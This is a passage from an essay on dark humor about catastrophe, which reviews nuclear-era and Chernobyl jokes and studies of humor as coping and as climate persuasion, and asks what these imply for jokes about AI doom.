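Lifton's ideas can support the view that nuclear humor numbs people by turning their own deaths into material for a rhyme, or the view that it interrupts numbing by making the language of nuclear planning sound insane. Boyer thinks that strategists' abstract vocabulary helped dull the public's sense of urgency. *Dr. Strangelove* parodies that vocabulary through a general who describes millions of American deaths as getting "our hair mussed". *The Last Laughs of Doomsday Humor* (2020) argues more hopefully that American black humor produced an "atomic laughter" that could register and criticize nuclear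 violence. But it bases this on a close reading of *Dr. Strangelove*, which can't show what audiences felt.

In an essay about modern life in general, Lifton (1968) found absurdity and mockery everywhere in postwar America, from Pop Art to slang. He traced them to a breakdown in the fit between people's inner lives and the world around them, which makes mockery a symptom. But he also wrote that a "leavening spirit of mockery" had enriched Russian intellectual life, so he evidently didn't regard it only as a way of avoiding things. He wasn't discussing jokes about the bomb, and neither remark is enough to tell what he would have said about them.

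### Jokes after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and people across Eastern Europe soon had jokes about it. In one, shoppers save money by buying bread from Kiev instead of fluorescent light bulbs. Another is about the May Day parade in Kiev, which the authorities held five days after the explosion. The party activists march first, followed by the youth activists, the union activists and finally the radioactivists. In a third, workers in Budapest celebrate the "radiant friendship" between Hungary and the Soviet Union.

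Davies (2003), in *Jokes That Follow Mass-Mediated Disasters in a Global Electronic Age*, takes these jokes from a 1988 article by the anthropologist László Kürti and compares them with Western jokes about disasters such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He blames the Western jokes on television, which shows mass death between commercials to people who are eating dinner and tells them how to feel. In Davies's view, viewers joke because they resent being told how to feel, much as East Europeans joked because their governments told them what to think. He thinks it unlikely that people tell such jokes to cope with grief, and says there is no reliable way to find out their deeper feelings.

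Davies's doubt is a useful caution against treating every sick joke as a sign of trauma. It also weakens his own explanation, because resentment is a feeling too, and he infers it from the jokes' content and timing. His claim that such jokes hardly existed before television is also questionable, because Boyer mentions "atomic" jokes from 1945, though these may have had little to do with the dead of Hiroshima.

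Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, wrote in 1986 that she asked for the latest joke whenever she arrived in Eastern Europe, because direct political questions made people nervous and there were no opinion surveys. Asking for a joke was a way to ask what people thought of Chernobyl. Read this way, the joke about bread from Kiev would suggest that people distrusted the city's food, or at least knew why someone might. Davies, in *Jokes as the Truth about Soviet Socialism*, likewise calls political jokes tiny areas of freedom and a good indication of how far people had turned against the system. He set this view of jokes as a thermometer against Obrdlik's claims about occupied Czechoslovakia.

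The Chernobyl jokes are about an accident that had already happened, and the people telling them had survived it. In September 2001, the folklorist Bill Ellis predicted that jokes about the World Trade Center would arrive in waves after a quiet period, according to Csaszi's *World Trade Center Jokes and Their Hungarian Reception*. Jokes about human extinction can only be told beforehand. Lehrer and Kubrick also had to joke about nuclear war in advance, so their work is a closer match for jokes about AI doom.

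### Whether comedy fed protest or replaced it

Public fear of nuclear weapons rose and fell in cycles. In Boyer's account, the second cycle began in 1954, when American hydrogen-bomb tests spread radioactive fallout. A campaign group called SANE formed in 1957 to demand a halt to testing, and by late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the temporary pause in testing to continue. In May 1960, thousands filled Madison Square Garden for a SANE rally. The Cuban Missile Crisis followed in 1962, and in September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

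The movement then collapsed quickly. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, a few months after *Dr. Strangelove* opened, and the organization disbanded. But the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Large-scale protest returned only in the early 1980s with the freeze campaign, which called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. More than 500,000 people rallied in New York's Central Park in 1982, the year *The Atomic Cafe* came out, and a younger generation discovered *Dr. Strangelove*.

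The timing of nuclear comedies is weak evidence about whether comedy encourages protest or replaces it. Comedy and protest flourished together in 1959 and 1982, but in 1964 audiences lined up for Kubrick's film while the peace groups were losing many of their members. Fear could have produced both the jokes and the marches, in which case they would rise together even if neither affected the other. Films also take time to make. Kubrick was working on his by April 1963, before the treaty, so its release date reflects his production schedule more than the public mood in 1964.

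Boyer attributes the quiet years to the treaty's reassuring effect, the disappearance of tests from view, publicity for peaceful nuclear power, the theory of deterrence and, above all from 1965, the Vietnam War. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63 percent of people named Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and 2 percent named nuclear war. Boyer doesn't list jokes as a cause. If jokes had been replacing protest, nuclear comedy should have been plentiful in those years, but he reports a steep decline in nuclear novels, films and television programs of all kinds. The same period is also a problem for the rival theory that jokes sustain protest, because the most celebrated nuclear comedy didn't keep the movement going through the next spring.

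Deciding between them would take evidence of what individual viewers feared and did before and after seeing the film. The reviewers and officials who argued about *Dr. Strangelove* recorded their own reactions. In an essay on nuclear films and fiction after the Cold War, Boyer and Eric Idsvoog called this material's emotional and psychological effects "an interesting unanswered question". Boyer does describe one test of a serious film. In 1970 two University of Missouri sociologists showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterward. Boyer wondered whether the effect lasted, and compared it to the way drivers slow down for a few miles after passing a terrible accident.

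Boyer's experience with students suggests that comedy can preserve a memory of nuclear danger without the fear. In 1989 he asked students at Northwestern University for their earliest nuclear memory, and a surprising number named an episode of the sitcom *Happy Days* about whether to build a fallout shelter. When the writer Jonathan Schell visited the campus and asked a large audience of students what they thought about human extinction, they responded with a long, embarrassed silence. These students had grown up as the Cold War was ending, so their silence may have had nothing to do with the sitcom.

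### How nuclear jokes differ from jokes about AI

Nuclear bombs had destroyed two cities, and later tests had put radioactive strontium into milk. Lehrer could assume that his audience believed the danger was real, so nobody could take his song as mockery of people who did. AI has not caused a comparable catastrophe, so jokes about AI doom have to borrow one from science fiction or a thought experiment. A listener may laugh because the danger seems ridiculous, and it is easier to discount the message when the danger is in dispute.

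No one had seen a nuclear war that killed everybody, just as no one has seen AI doom, so the contrast between the two shouldn't be overdone. After the tests went underground, even the explosions were out of sight. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed in 1967 that people couldn't see or smell the missiles "and so we scarcely think of them". AI doom is in some ways more like the nuclear threat of those years than like the threat of 1962, so by benign violation theory it should be easier to joke about.

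Hardly anyone handled a warhead, though, while more than a billion people use AI. "Familiarity takes the sting out of practically anything, even Armageddon," the journalist P. E. Schneider wrote in 1966, about weapons his readers never touched. Boyer thinks glowing publicity for nuclear power and medicine partly drew attention away from the bomb. With AI, the useful product and the feared one can be the same program, and someone asking it for a recipe may joke about being polite so that it spares them.

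Satirists of the bomb also had officials to contradict. Kubrick's film and *The Atomic Cafe* are funny largely because officials insist that everything is under control. Before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman joked that AI would probably end the world, so satirists have little to expose except that he went on to build it. An AI accident that people survived might bring back the older kind of joke. The Chernobyl jokes suggest that it would target whoever had played down the danger.

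## Studies of whether dark jokes help people cope

Nobody measured whether laughing made Lehrer's or Kubrick's audiences less frightened. Psychologists have since tested the effect of jokes in laboratories and online, usually by showing people distressing pictures. Most of these experiments find that people feel somewhat better after a joke, but researchers disagree about whether it takes their minds off what is distressing them or changes how they see it. That difference matters for jokes about AI doom.

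### Jokes as a distraction

Strick, Holland and colleagues (2009), in *Finding Comfort in a Joke*, suspected that jokes help mainly by keeping the mind busy, because making sense of something that doesn't fit leaves less attention for feeling bad. The researchers showed people neutral, mildly unpleasant and very unpleasant pictures. After each picture, they presented something funny or something equally pleasant that wasn't funny, and people then rated their feelings. After both mildly and very unpleasant pictures, people felt less bad following the funny material than following the other material, so pleasantness alone can't explain the difference.

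Humor made no difference after neutral pictures, which fits the relief theorists' view that a joke needs tension to relieve. Material that took more mental effort also gave more relief. If distraction explains this, the overlord line should give little relief to people who know it by heart, and any relief should fade once their attention returns to AI.

Researchers have found physical signs of relief as well as people's own reports of it. In *A short humorous intervention protects against subsequent psychological stress*, people exposed to humor before a stressful event had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. They also tolerated more pain, but earlier researchers had seen similar pain tolerance after sad film clips and favorite music, so any distraction might have worked as well.

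Distraction can also affect memory. In *Humor in the Eye Tracker*, Strick, Holland and colleagues describe a robust finding that people easily remember funny material, and that this weakens their memory of serious material they took in at about the same time. Someone who reads an article on AI risk that opens with a robot joke may remember the joke best.

Kugler and Kuhbandner (2015), in *That's not funny!*, tested memory for disturbing pictures. They showed 63 students 24 negative and 24 neutral pictures with captions that were funny, coolly rational or descriptive. Compared with descriptive captions, funny ones made the negative pictures feel less unpleasant by about 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. The effect size (d), which compares the difference with how much scores vary, was 0.81. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Rational captions didn't make the pictures feel reliably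 less unpleasant.

In a surprise test soon afterward, the students listed fewer of the negative pictures that had come with funny captions, by about eight percentage points. But when they saw the pictures again, they recognized them just as well as the others. Kugler and Kuhbandner consider this close to ideal, because people feel better and can still retrieve the information when something reminds them of it. It is less ideal when people are rarely reminded of a danger. Someone who thinks of AI doom only when they see a headline about it may not think of it when choosing a career. Rational captions also reduced recall, so the effect wasn't unique to humor.

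### Good-natured and mocking jokes

Making up a joke takes more effort than reading one, and the kind of joke also matters. In *Humour as emotion regulation*, Samson and Gross (2012) showed 40 people, mostly students at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, 30 pictures of things like corpses, car accidents and dangerous animals. Participants rated their negative feelings from 0 to 6, then saw the pictures again and either just looked, made a good-natured joke, or mocked them from a position of superiority. The researchers supplied sample remarks in case anyone got stuck. For a picture of a snake with its prey, the mocking sample was "Nourishing my future handbag," and the good-natured one was about biting off more than one can chew.

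Negative feeling averaged 3.42 at first. It fell by 0.89 points when people made good-natured jokes, 0.58 when they made mocking ones and 0.26 when they only looked again. When Samson and Gross repeated the experiment with 37 Stanford students, the drops were 0.78, 0.54 and 0.11. Good-natured joking therefore reduced distress by about two-thirds of a point more than a second look did, but most of the distress remained. The two kinds of joke were equally hard to make up, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference in their effects.

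The mockery in these experiments targeted whatever the picture showed, including injured or disabled people. Jokes about AI doom more often mock someone powerful, like the protest poster with the message that even the CEOs will die. Samson and Gross point out that prisoners of war have found it useful to joke about their guards because it gave them a sense of mastery over a situation they couldn't control. Mocking AI companies may bring more comfort than mocking accident victims did, but these experiments didn't include powerful targets.

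Most studies measure feelings straight after each joke, but *Humorous Coping and Serious Reappraisal* describes a longer test. In it, 57 people looked at negative pictures and responded naturally, with humor, or by seriously rethinking what they saw. Humor was harder than serious rethinking but reduced negative feelings more, and it still had the advantage when people saw the pictures again a week later. That is encouraging, because the effect of a mere distraction should have worn off by then. But these were pictures they had already joked about, whereas someone who worries about AI keeps meeting new alarming stories and would have to find something funny in each.

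### Joking about one's own troubles

*Differential effects of stress-related and stress-unrelated humor in remitted depression* (Braniecka, Wołkowicz and colleagues, 2022) examined humor about people's real problems, rather than about pictures of threats, such as sharks, that can't harm the viewer. The 94 participants had fully or partly recovered from depression. Each described a current problem and spent about eight minutes dwelling on it. One group then wrote down what they feared would happen and, in an escalation much like the paperclip story's, kept answering the question "And then what?" until the story became ridiculous. They then continued it to an absurdly happy ending. Another group did the same with a fictional stranger's problem, and the rest wrote a realistic account of how their own problem might turn out.

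Negative emotions dropped sharply both in people who joked about their own problem (d = 1.05) and in those who joked about a stranger's (d = 1.70). The realistic writers felt no better at first, but their negative emotions had eased about twenty minutes later. By then, the joking groups had lost their extra cheerfulness but still felt less bad than before they joked.

Braniecka and colleagues found that joking about a stranger reduced negative emotions more than joking about one's own problem. They had expected people to benefit most from joking about their own problem, because it would make them face it and see it differently. Joking about a stranger also did more to keep the problem out of mind. During a 15-minute film about forest birds, people who had joked about a stranger thought of their own problem 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.9 times for those who had written realistically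 and 2.6 times for those who had joked about their own problem.

If the same is true of AI, people who want a break from worrying about it would do better to joke about something else. Jokes about robot overlords would give less relief, but they wouldn't stop people from thinking about AI. The result may not apply to people with a history of depression, who tend to get stuck in distressing thoughts. Thoughts that intrude while someone watches a film about birds also aren't necessarily useful.

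### Memes during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers study a threat that everyone shared. According to CloudResearch's *Can Funny Pandemic Memes Help Get You Through COVID-19 Related Stress?*, Jessica Myrick and two colleagues ran an experiment in December 2020 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people take part in research studies. One colleague, Robin Nabi, had helped develop the idea of message discounting. Each of the 748 participants saw three images. Half saw memes, such as a cat or dog with a funny caption, and the others saw plain text on colored backgrounds.

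In *Consuming Memes During the COVID Pandemic*, Myrick, Nabi and Eng (2022) report that the memes amused people and produced more positive emotion, but they found no difference in anxiety, stress about COVID or people's confidence that they could cope with the pandemic. Myrick wasn't surprised, and said in Penn State's *Viewing memes online increases positive emotions, helps cope with pandemic* that lowering such stress would take "a lot more than a few cats".

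That headline's claim that memes help people cope relies on an indirect effect. Memes produced positive emotions, people with more positive emotions felt more able to cope, and a statistical model combined these two links. But the researchers randomly assigned only the memes, not people's moods, so feeling able to cope could have made people more cheerful rather than the other way around.

The subject of the memes also mattered. People who saw captions about COVID were less stressed about it and thought more deeply about what they had seen than people who saw other captions, and those who thought more deeply were more confident that they could cope. Viewers found animal memes cuter than memes with people in them, but thought about them less and felt less able to cope. These results favor jokes about the threat itself, whereas Braniecka's patients did better with jokes about something else.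 One possible reason is that the patients had just spent eight minutes brooding on a private trouble, while pandemic memes are about a trouble everyone has. As Obrdlik argued about occupied Czechoslovakia, a shared joke can assure people that they aren't alone with their trouble. Jokes about AI doom are also about a shared trouble, at least among people who worry about it.

Other pandemic experiments found more relief. *Funny and meaningful* (Strick, 2021) reports six studies of uplifting media messages from the first months of the crisis, three of which measured people's emotions before and after viewing. Messages that were only funny reduced negative emotions but didn't increase positive ones, while messages that were also moving did both, in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. These findings may be compatible with Myrick's null results for anxiety and stress, because Strick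 asked about negative emotions in general, and a person can feel less gloomy for a few minutes while still being just as worried about catching the virus.

### Humor styles and distress

In all these experiments, researchers tell or show people what to laugh at. Other researchers study how people joke in everyday life, usually with the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which Rod Martin and colleagues published in 2003. It distinguishes affiliative humor, which amuses others and strengthens friendships; self-enhancing humor, which keeps up a person's own spirits under stress; aggressive humor, which belittles others; and self-defeating humor, in which people belittle themselves to win approval.

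Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Relation Between Humor Styles and Subjective Well-Being Vary Across Culture*, combined 85 studies with 27,562 participants. Aggressive and self-defeating humor together had a correlation of 0.18 with distress and other signs of low well-being, which accounts for only about 3 percent of the differences between people. Pooling the two styles probably understates the link for one of them. An earlier analysis of 37 studies, which Jiang and colleagues summarize, linked self-defeating humor to poorer mental health but found no significant link for aggressive humor.

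*Associations between psychological needs satisfaction, humor styles, and psychological distress* (Maronchuk, Schurr and colleagues, 2026) found the same split among 226 university students in Innsbruck, Austria. Distress correlated positively with self-defeating humor (0.33), negatively with self-enhancing humor (−0.40), and not significantly with aggressive humor. The students answered between 2016 and 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot.

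The link between self-defeating humor and distress doesn't show that joking about AI doom is bad for people, because self-defeating jokes are typically about the teller's own weaknesses, while the overlord line is about everyone's. The label "dark humor" is also confusing, since *Understanding the Association Between Humor and Emotional Distress* applies it to malicious, mean-spirited joking. Gallows humor is closest to the self-enhancing style, which is linked to less distress in these surveys. But that result is partly built into the questionnaire, which includes the statement "My humorous outlook on life keeps me from getting too upset or depressed". People who agree with it have already reported that joking works for them, so they tend to be less distressed.

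A correlation also doesn't show whether joking affects distress or distress affects joking. To separate the two, Fox, Hunter and Jones (2016), in *Longitudinal Associations Between Humor Styles and Psychosocial Adjustment in Adolescence*, questioned 1,234 pupils aged 11 to 13 at six English schools twice, about 200 days apart. Pupils who used more self-defeating humor at the start had a larger rise in depressive symptoms, after allowing for the symptoms they already had. Pupils with more depressive symptoms at the start also came to use more self-defeating humor, and Fox and colleagues suspect that each reinforces the other.

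Their results for self-enhancing humor are more relevant to gallows humor but less encouraging. Pupils who joked to keep their spirits up had fewer depressive symptoms in both surveys, but this style of humor didn't predict any change in symptoms between them. This fits McGraw's "thermometer" view, in which cheerful joking is a sign that a child is already coping. However, the pupils weren't joking about a catastrophe, and a joke could help for an evening without having an effect that a survey would detect 200 days later.

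Studies of memes also leave cause and effect unclear. The review *Mental health memes* reports that 47 percent of college students in one study said they used memes to relieve psychiatric symptoms. It also cites a Spanish study which found that people with poorer well-being shared more memes about mental health. The Spanish result could mean that memes make people feel worse, but it fits equally well with people who already feel bad using memes for relief, as the students said they did.

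### Dark humor among young people

Journalists often describe dark humor as the natural style of people now in their teens and twenties. In The Irish Times' *Is it any wonder Gen Z has embraced dark, gallows humour?*, published in January 2026, the psychologist Charlotte Armitage attributes it to growing up with the climate crisis, economic insecurity and constant news of disaster. She thinks joking gives people a "breathing space" from which they can return to what hurts. She also warns that someone who answers all pain with dark jokes may be avoiding it, and that a constant supply of them online risks "normalising despair", making hopelessness seem inevitable.

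Armitage's warning is plausible, but it is a professional opinion that the article doesn't test. The article's figures also don't show that such joking is common. It cites a Morning Consult report in which 4 percent of this generation said they used humor, often dark or ironic, to discuss serious global issues. It also mentions more than 30 billion views for TikTok videos with tags such as #darkhumor, but those videos could be about any subject.

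Small studies of young people have linked joking to both relief and avoidance. Pacific Islander boys in the focus groups for *It Would Ruin My Life* described humor as a shield against emotional pain and a way to stay close to friends, but sometimes also as an obstacle to dealing with serious problems. When some cried while talking about their struggles, teasing from the others eased the atmosphere. *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* examined what young psychiatric patients in Britain posted around the time they had harmed themselves. In one post, the patient joked about deserving an Oscar for managing a recent crisis. The researchers interpreted some of the humorous images as drawing attention away from the underlying feeling.

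Research on anxiety about AI mostly concerns fears less drastic than extinction. The questionnaire in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, a 2026 study, has 21 statements, including ones about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, becoming dependent on it and finding humanoid machines scary. A student could score high without having thought about extinction. A paperclip meme that eased only the fear of extinction might barely change that student's score.

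### Relief and the danger itself

People who laughed at a picture of a car accident, like Freud's condemned man, could do nothing to change what had happened, so it didn't matter whether they stopped thinking about the victims. But people who laugh at AI doom can still act. Relief might make that easier, because people who are less frightened can bear to think about the problem, or it might remove the discomfort that made them want to think about it.

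Coping studies leave this question open because they usually measure feelings rather than actions. People in December 2020 could still protect themselves and others from COVID, but Myrick's published results concern their mood, stress and confidence in coping. That confidence is also ambiguous, because people can feel able to cope with a threat either when they have a plan or when they have stopped paying attention to it.

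Studies hint that humor could make people either more or less attentive to a danger. Captions about COVID made people think harder than other captions did, but people who saw memes of any kind thought less about what they had seen than people who saw plain text. *Humor Coping Reduces the Positive Relationship between Avoidance Coping Strategies* notes that people who cope through humor also tend to use strategies for both facing problems and avoiding them, so joking about a danger doesn't show which a person is doing. Samson and Gross mention a 1993 finding that cheerful 12-year-olds went on to have higher death rates, and suggest that the children may have worried too little about risks to their health. Cheerfulness is a broader trait than joking, and the explanation is a guess, but it illustrates how feeling better could leave a person less safe.

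Armitage's best example of useful gallows humor comes from hospitals, where staff joke grimly so that they can look at unbearable things without being paralyzed. Hospital staff have to go back to the patient after the joke, while most people who laugh at a meme about AI doom have no such duty and can scroll on to something else.

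## Experiments with funny messages about climate change

Researchers have run more controlled tests of humor about climate change than about any other global threat. People can scroll past a climate joke as easily as one about AI doom, but researchers have asked them what they believe and intend to do after seeing one. In most of these tests, some people see a funny message, others see a serious or unrelated one, and everyone then answers the same questions. Because researchers assign the messages at random, a reliable difference between the groups' answers should come from the messages.

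### Fear and humor among young adults

Climate campaigners have usually tried to frighten people, so Chris Skurka and three colleagues compared fear with humor in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (2018). They showed young adults a frightening, funny or purely informational video about climate change, or a control video. Those who saw the frightening or funny video had stronger intentions to take part in climate activism than those who saw the control video, but only the frightening video directly raised perceived risk.

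Campaigners would welcome a funny video that makes people readier to act without scaring them, but the effect on activism didn't reappear when Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. They used the same videos, questions and design with a similar group of people, and registered their plans beforehand so they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis later. Neither video increased activism intentions this time, and the frightening one didn't raise perceived risk either. The entry *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt.

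Fear failed along with humor in the replication, so the result doesn't show that joking is the weaker method. Skurka and colleagues mention that persuasion is hard to study on an issue that changes quickly. By the second experiment, young adults may have heard so much about the climate that another video of any kind added little. AI is changing even faster, so a finding about an AI joke could be out of date before anyone repeats the experiment.

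The effect of humor did depend on age in both experiments. In the replication, the funny video raised perceived risk among people aged 18 to 21.9 but not among older participants. The 21.9 cutoff is presumably the age at which the effect stopped being statistically reliable. Because the age difference appeared in both experiments, it deserves more trust than most subgroup results. If it holds for AI, the video creators at the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp could expect to persuade first-year students more easily than people a few years older.

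### Jokes over nature footage

Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022), in *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals*, tested humor on adults of all ages. Their 1,507 American participants included about equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and slightly fewer independents. One group watched just over a minute of waterfalls, mountains, forests and night skies with uplifting music. A second group saw the same footage with a comedian's commentary instead of the music. In one version she played the quirky presenter of a nature series, and in another she spoke for the scenery, including a sinkhole that boasted of being dangerous. The nature videos ended with a message that Earth was "awesome" or "hilarious" and a request to help keep it that way by acting on climate change or air pollution. A control group watched travel tips or footage from factories.

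People who saw the comedy were a little more certain than the control group that climate change is happening, and thought it a little riskier. Each difference was between a fifth and a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The comedy had no reliable effect on support for low-carbon policies or on intentions to take part in activism or do things like recycling. The videos with music raised all five measures above the control group's.

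Skurka and colleagues conclude that parody can change beliefs, and suggest that it doesn't change plans because amusement, unlike awe, gives people no particular urge to act. But the mountain scenery or the request to take action could have changed people's beliefs without the jokes, because the control group got neither. Comparing the comedy version with the music version is a fairer test of the jokes, because both used the same footage. The comedy did no better on any measure, and did worse on policy support and both kinds of intention. Talking over the footage may have weakened its effect, though the music may also have added to it.

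Viewers also didn't find the comedy very funny. They rated it 4.1 out of 7 for amusement on average, compared with 3.7 for the travel tips and factory footage. The researchers think they may have underestimated humor because the comedy had little to do with climate change until the closing request. The paperclip story doesn't have this problem, because nobody can get the joke without thinking about the danger.

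The effects differed somewhat by party. The comedy strengthened belief in climate change among Republicans, had no reliable effect on belief among Democrats, and raised perceived risk most clearly among Democrats. It did nothing for independents on either measure. The researchers hadn't registered their prediction about parties in advance, and testing several groups on several measures usually turns up a few differences by chance. Still, it is encouraging that the comedy, which avoided political arguments and jokes about conservatives, didn't backfire among Republicans.

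The study's only measure of behavior was whether participants clicked a link to learn more about protecting the environment. Only 23 did, which was too few to compare the videos, so the researchers left this measure out of their results. Average scores for intended activism were near the middle of the scale, so many people who said they might contact an official or join a campaign evidently didn't click the link.

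### Irony that viewers misread

Unlike the nature parodies, satirical news programs contain an argument about the climate. In a 2013 experiment reported in *Climate as Comedy*, Brewer and McKnight (2015) showed 424 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, about a minute of *The Daily Show*, *The Colbert Report* or a program about hunting for Bigfoot. Both comedy clips were about a physicist who had doubted global warming, took research money from oil billionaires, and then concluded it was real.

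People who watched Jon Stewart's clip from *The Daily Show* rated their certainty that global warming was happening at 6.9 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.8 for Stephen Colbert's viewers and 6.3 for the Bigfoot group. These are small effects (d = 0.30 and 0.26). Nobody saw a serious report of the same story, so the jokes may have contributed nothing. News that a skeptic had changed his mind against his funders' presumed wishes might be just as persuasive from an ordinary newsreader.

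Stewart told the story sarcastically and used his face and hands to show what he really thought. Colbert stayed in character as a conservative talk show host and announced, deadpan, that there was no national consensus on climate change. Sixty-seven percent of Stewart's viewers realized that he believed in global warming, compared with 52 percent of Colbert's. Liberals and conservatives understood Stewart about equally well, but 65 percent of liberals and only 41 percent of conservatives saw that Colbert accepted the science. Another 22 percent of conservatives thought he believed that warming wasn't happening. Viewers rated the two clips about equally funny and equally serious, so the ratings didn't reveal how many had misunderstood Colbert.

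The overlord line is closer to Colbert's performance than to Stewart's, because the speaker plays someone foolish and leaves listeners to work out what he or she really thinks. The results for Colbert suggest that listeners will often hear their own opinion in the line. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can take it as mockery of people who worry, while a worried listener can take it as an admission that the speaker is worried too.

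Misreading didn't noticeably weaken Colbert's clip. His viewers became about as certain of global warming as Stewart's did. Brewer and McKnight found no sign that either clip worked less well on conservatives, but no more than about 40 conservatives could have seen Colbert's, too few to reveal a modest difference. People who thought the host believed in warming were also more certain of it themselves, by more than a point. They may have learned from him or assumed that a comedian they liked agreed with them.

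Satirists can also lose an audience by being too even-handed. In a 2019 study, Becker and Anderson found that people quickly discounted a Weather Channel piece that mocked both people who accept human responsibility for climate change and people who reject it, and they saw more strategic value in satire that takes a side. People who joke about AI often mock both anxious researchers and boastful companies, which is fine as comedy but could leave an audience thinking that nobody in the argument deserves their attention.

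### A joke with a fact in it

John Oliver sided with climate scientists on *Last Week Tonight* in May 2014. He complained that television news pits one scientist against one skeptic, as if experts were evenly divided, and then staged a "statistically representative" debate. Three skeptics sat opposite 97 people, most in lab coats, who accepted human-caused warming and all talked at once until nobody could hear the skeptics. The numbers came from a survey of scientific papers, in which 97 percent of those that took a position agreed that humans were causing global warming.

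Brewer and McKnight (2017), in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate*, showed this segment to 138 people and an Oliver segment about internet regulation to 150 others. On a seven-point scale of belief in global warming, the climate group scored 0.33 points higher. On a question about what most scientists believe, it scored 0.58 points higher, an effect nearly twice as large (d = 0.44). A statistical model suggested that people learned how many scientists agreed and then adjusted their own beliefs, though it can't rule out other explanations.

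The effect on people's own belief in global warming depends on who is counted. The researchers dropped 15 people from the climate group because they couldn't report what Oliver thought about the subject. These people were also less likely to believe in global warming, so dropping them raised the group's average, and the control group wasn't screened in a similar way. When the 15 are included, the effect is no longer statistically significant. The effect on what people thought scientists believed remains significant.

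The segment had the most effect on people with little interest in the environment. Among the least interested, the estimated score for scientists' beliefs was 4.5 in the control group and 5.9 in the climate group, while among the most interested it barely differed. Comedy programs can reach uninterested people because many viewers watch them for entertainment. Campaigners who hope that jokes will spread the warning about AI want to reach the same audience.

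Comedians couldn't copy Oliver's method directly, because experts agree far less about AI doom than about climate change. Putting 97 frightened computer scientists and three calm ones on stage would misrepresent the dispute between people like Paul Christiano and people like Sayash Kapoor. But a comedian could build a joke around another fact that viewers can check, such as what the Claude agent did on GitHub.

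### How opposite effects cancel

Droog and Burgers tried to explain why satire so often seems not to change opinions. In early 2022 they ran six online experiments with 3,139 Americans, two each on climate change, student debt and Brexit. Participants read an invented transcript from *The Daily Show* that introduced the issue, gave some facts and ended with either a joke or a serious remark. Some jokes compared the issue with something else. For example, one called student debt "the new herpes" because almost everybody has it and it stays with you. Other jokes exaggerated, such as one in which graduates were still repaying their loans after a thousand years in heaven. The serious version said they were still repaying them in middle age.

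For each issue, the researchers measured discounting and mental effort in one experiment and emotions in another. They also asked people how far they agreed with a statement, which for climate change was that it is a problem for the planet. The average scores for climate change were:

| | Comparison joke | Exaggeration | Serious ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: humor (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.47 | 2.25 |
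| First experiment: discounting (1–7) | 3.06 | 3.22 | 2.19 |
| First experiment: agreement (0–100) | 82.1 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Second experiment: worry (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.70 | 4.13 |
| Second experiment: anger (1–7) | 2.31 | 2.50 | 3.18 |
| Second experiment: agreement (0–100) | 78.5 | 80.3 | 79.4 |

In the second experiment, people who read the comparison joke were 0.83 points less worried than people who read the serious ending. Worry after the exaggeration joke fell between the two and didn't differ reliably from either. Both jokes reduced anger. Agreement hardly changed, and the larger difference in agreement in the first experiment wasn't statistically significant. Across all three issues, the correlation between reading a joke and agreeing was practically zero (0.03 in the first set of experiments and −0.01 in the second).

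Droog and Burgers think the jokes influenced opinion in several ways that offset each other. They estimated each influence by multiplying how much a joke changed a reaction by how strongly that reaction was associated with agreement. In the first set of experiments, jokes made the message funnier, and people who found it funnier agreed more, for an effect of +0.23 in standardized units. Jokes also made people discount the message, and people who discounted it agreed less, for an effect of −0.15. Neither reaction explained the remaining effect of −0.06. The three effects add up to 0.02, which is close to zero.

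The results for emotions were similar in the second set. Finding the message funny again went with more agreement (+0.16), and so did feeling less angry (+0.06). Feeling less worried went with less agreement (−0.18). The link with anger surprised Droog and Burgers, who had expected angry readers to agree more. They suggest that the message made people angry without giving them anything to do about it. Many Americans are already angry with AI companies, so a joke that calmed them might make them more receptive, though it might also leave them less inclined to protest.

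These opposite effects can all occur in the same reader. She likes the joke and warms to its point, but she also worries less and takes the point a little less seriously, and she ends up with the opinion she started with.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. People were randomly assigned to read a joke, but not to find it funny or dismiss it. People who already thought the climate was in trouble may have enjoyed the joke more, and people who thought the problem exaggerated may have been readier to call the message a joke. If so, part of the apparent effect of amusement or discounting would reflect opinions people already held. Droog and Burgers say researchers should test the explanation by deliberately changing each reaction. No one answered questions about both discounting and worry, so the experiments can't show how those two reactions combine. People rated climate change as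 a problem at about 80 out of 100 even after the serious ending, so jokes had limited room to raise the rating.

Readers of the jokes discounted the message only modestly, averaging between 2.95 and 3.85 out of 7 on the discounting questions, below the midpoint for every issue. Most didn't dismiss the message as just a joke, but they took it somewhat less seriously than readers of the serious version did.

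People may discount a message slightly more when it comes from a comedian, even if it contains no joke. For student debt and Brexit, some people read the serious ending attributed to Lester Holt, an NBC newsreader, instead of Noah. Readers discounted the words more when they were attributed to Noah, though the difference was reliable only for Brexit. If a campaign hires a funny YouTuber to give a serious warning about AI, people might discount the warning slightly more, but it could reach a much larger audience.

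The experiments did not support the idea that understanding a joke distracts people from arguing against its message. The jokes were no harder to understand than the serious endings, and comparisons took no more effort than exaggerations. This weakens the case for expecting the paperclip story to be more persuasive than the overlord line. It doesn't settle the question, because the transcripts explained each comparison in the next sentence, while readers of the paperclip story have to work out for themselves why a machine with the goal of making paperclips would kill anyone.

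### After a week

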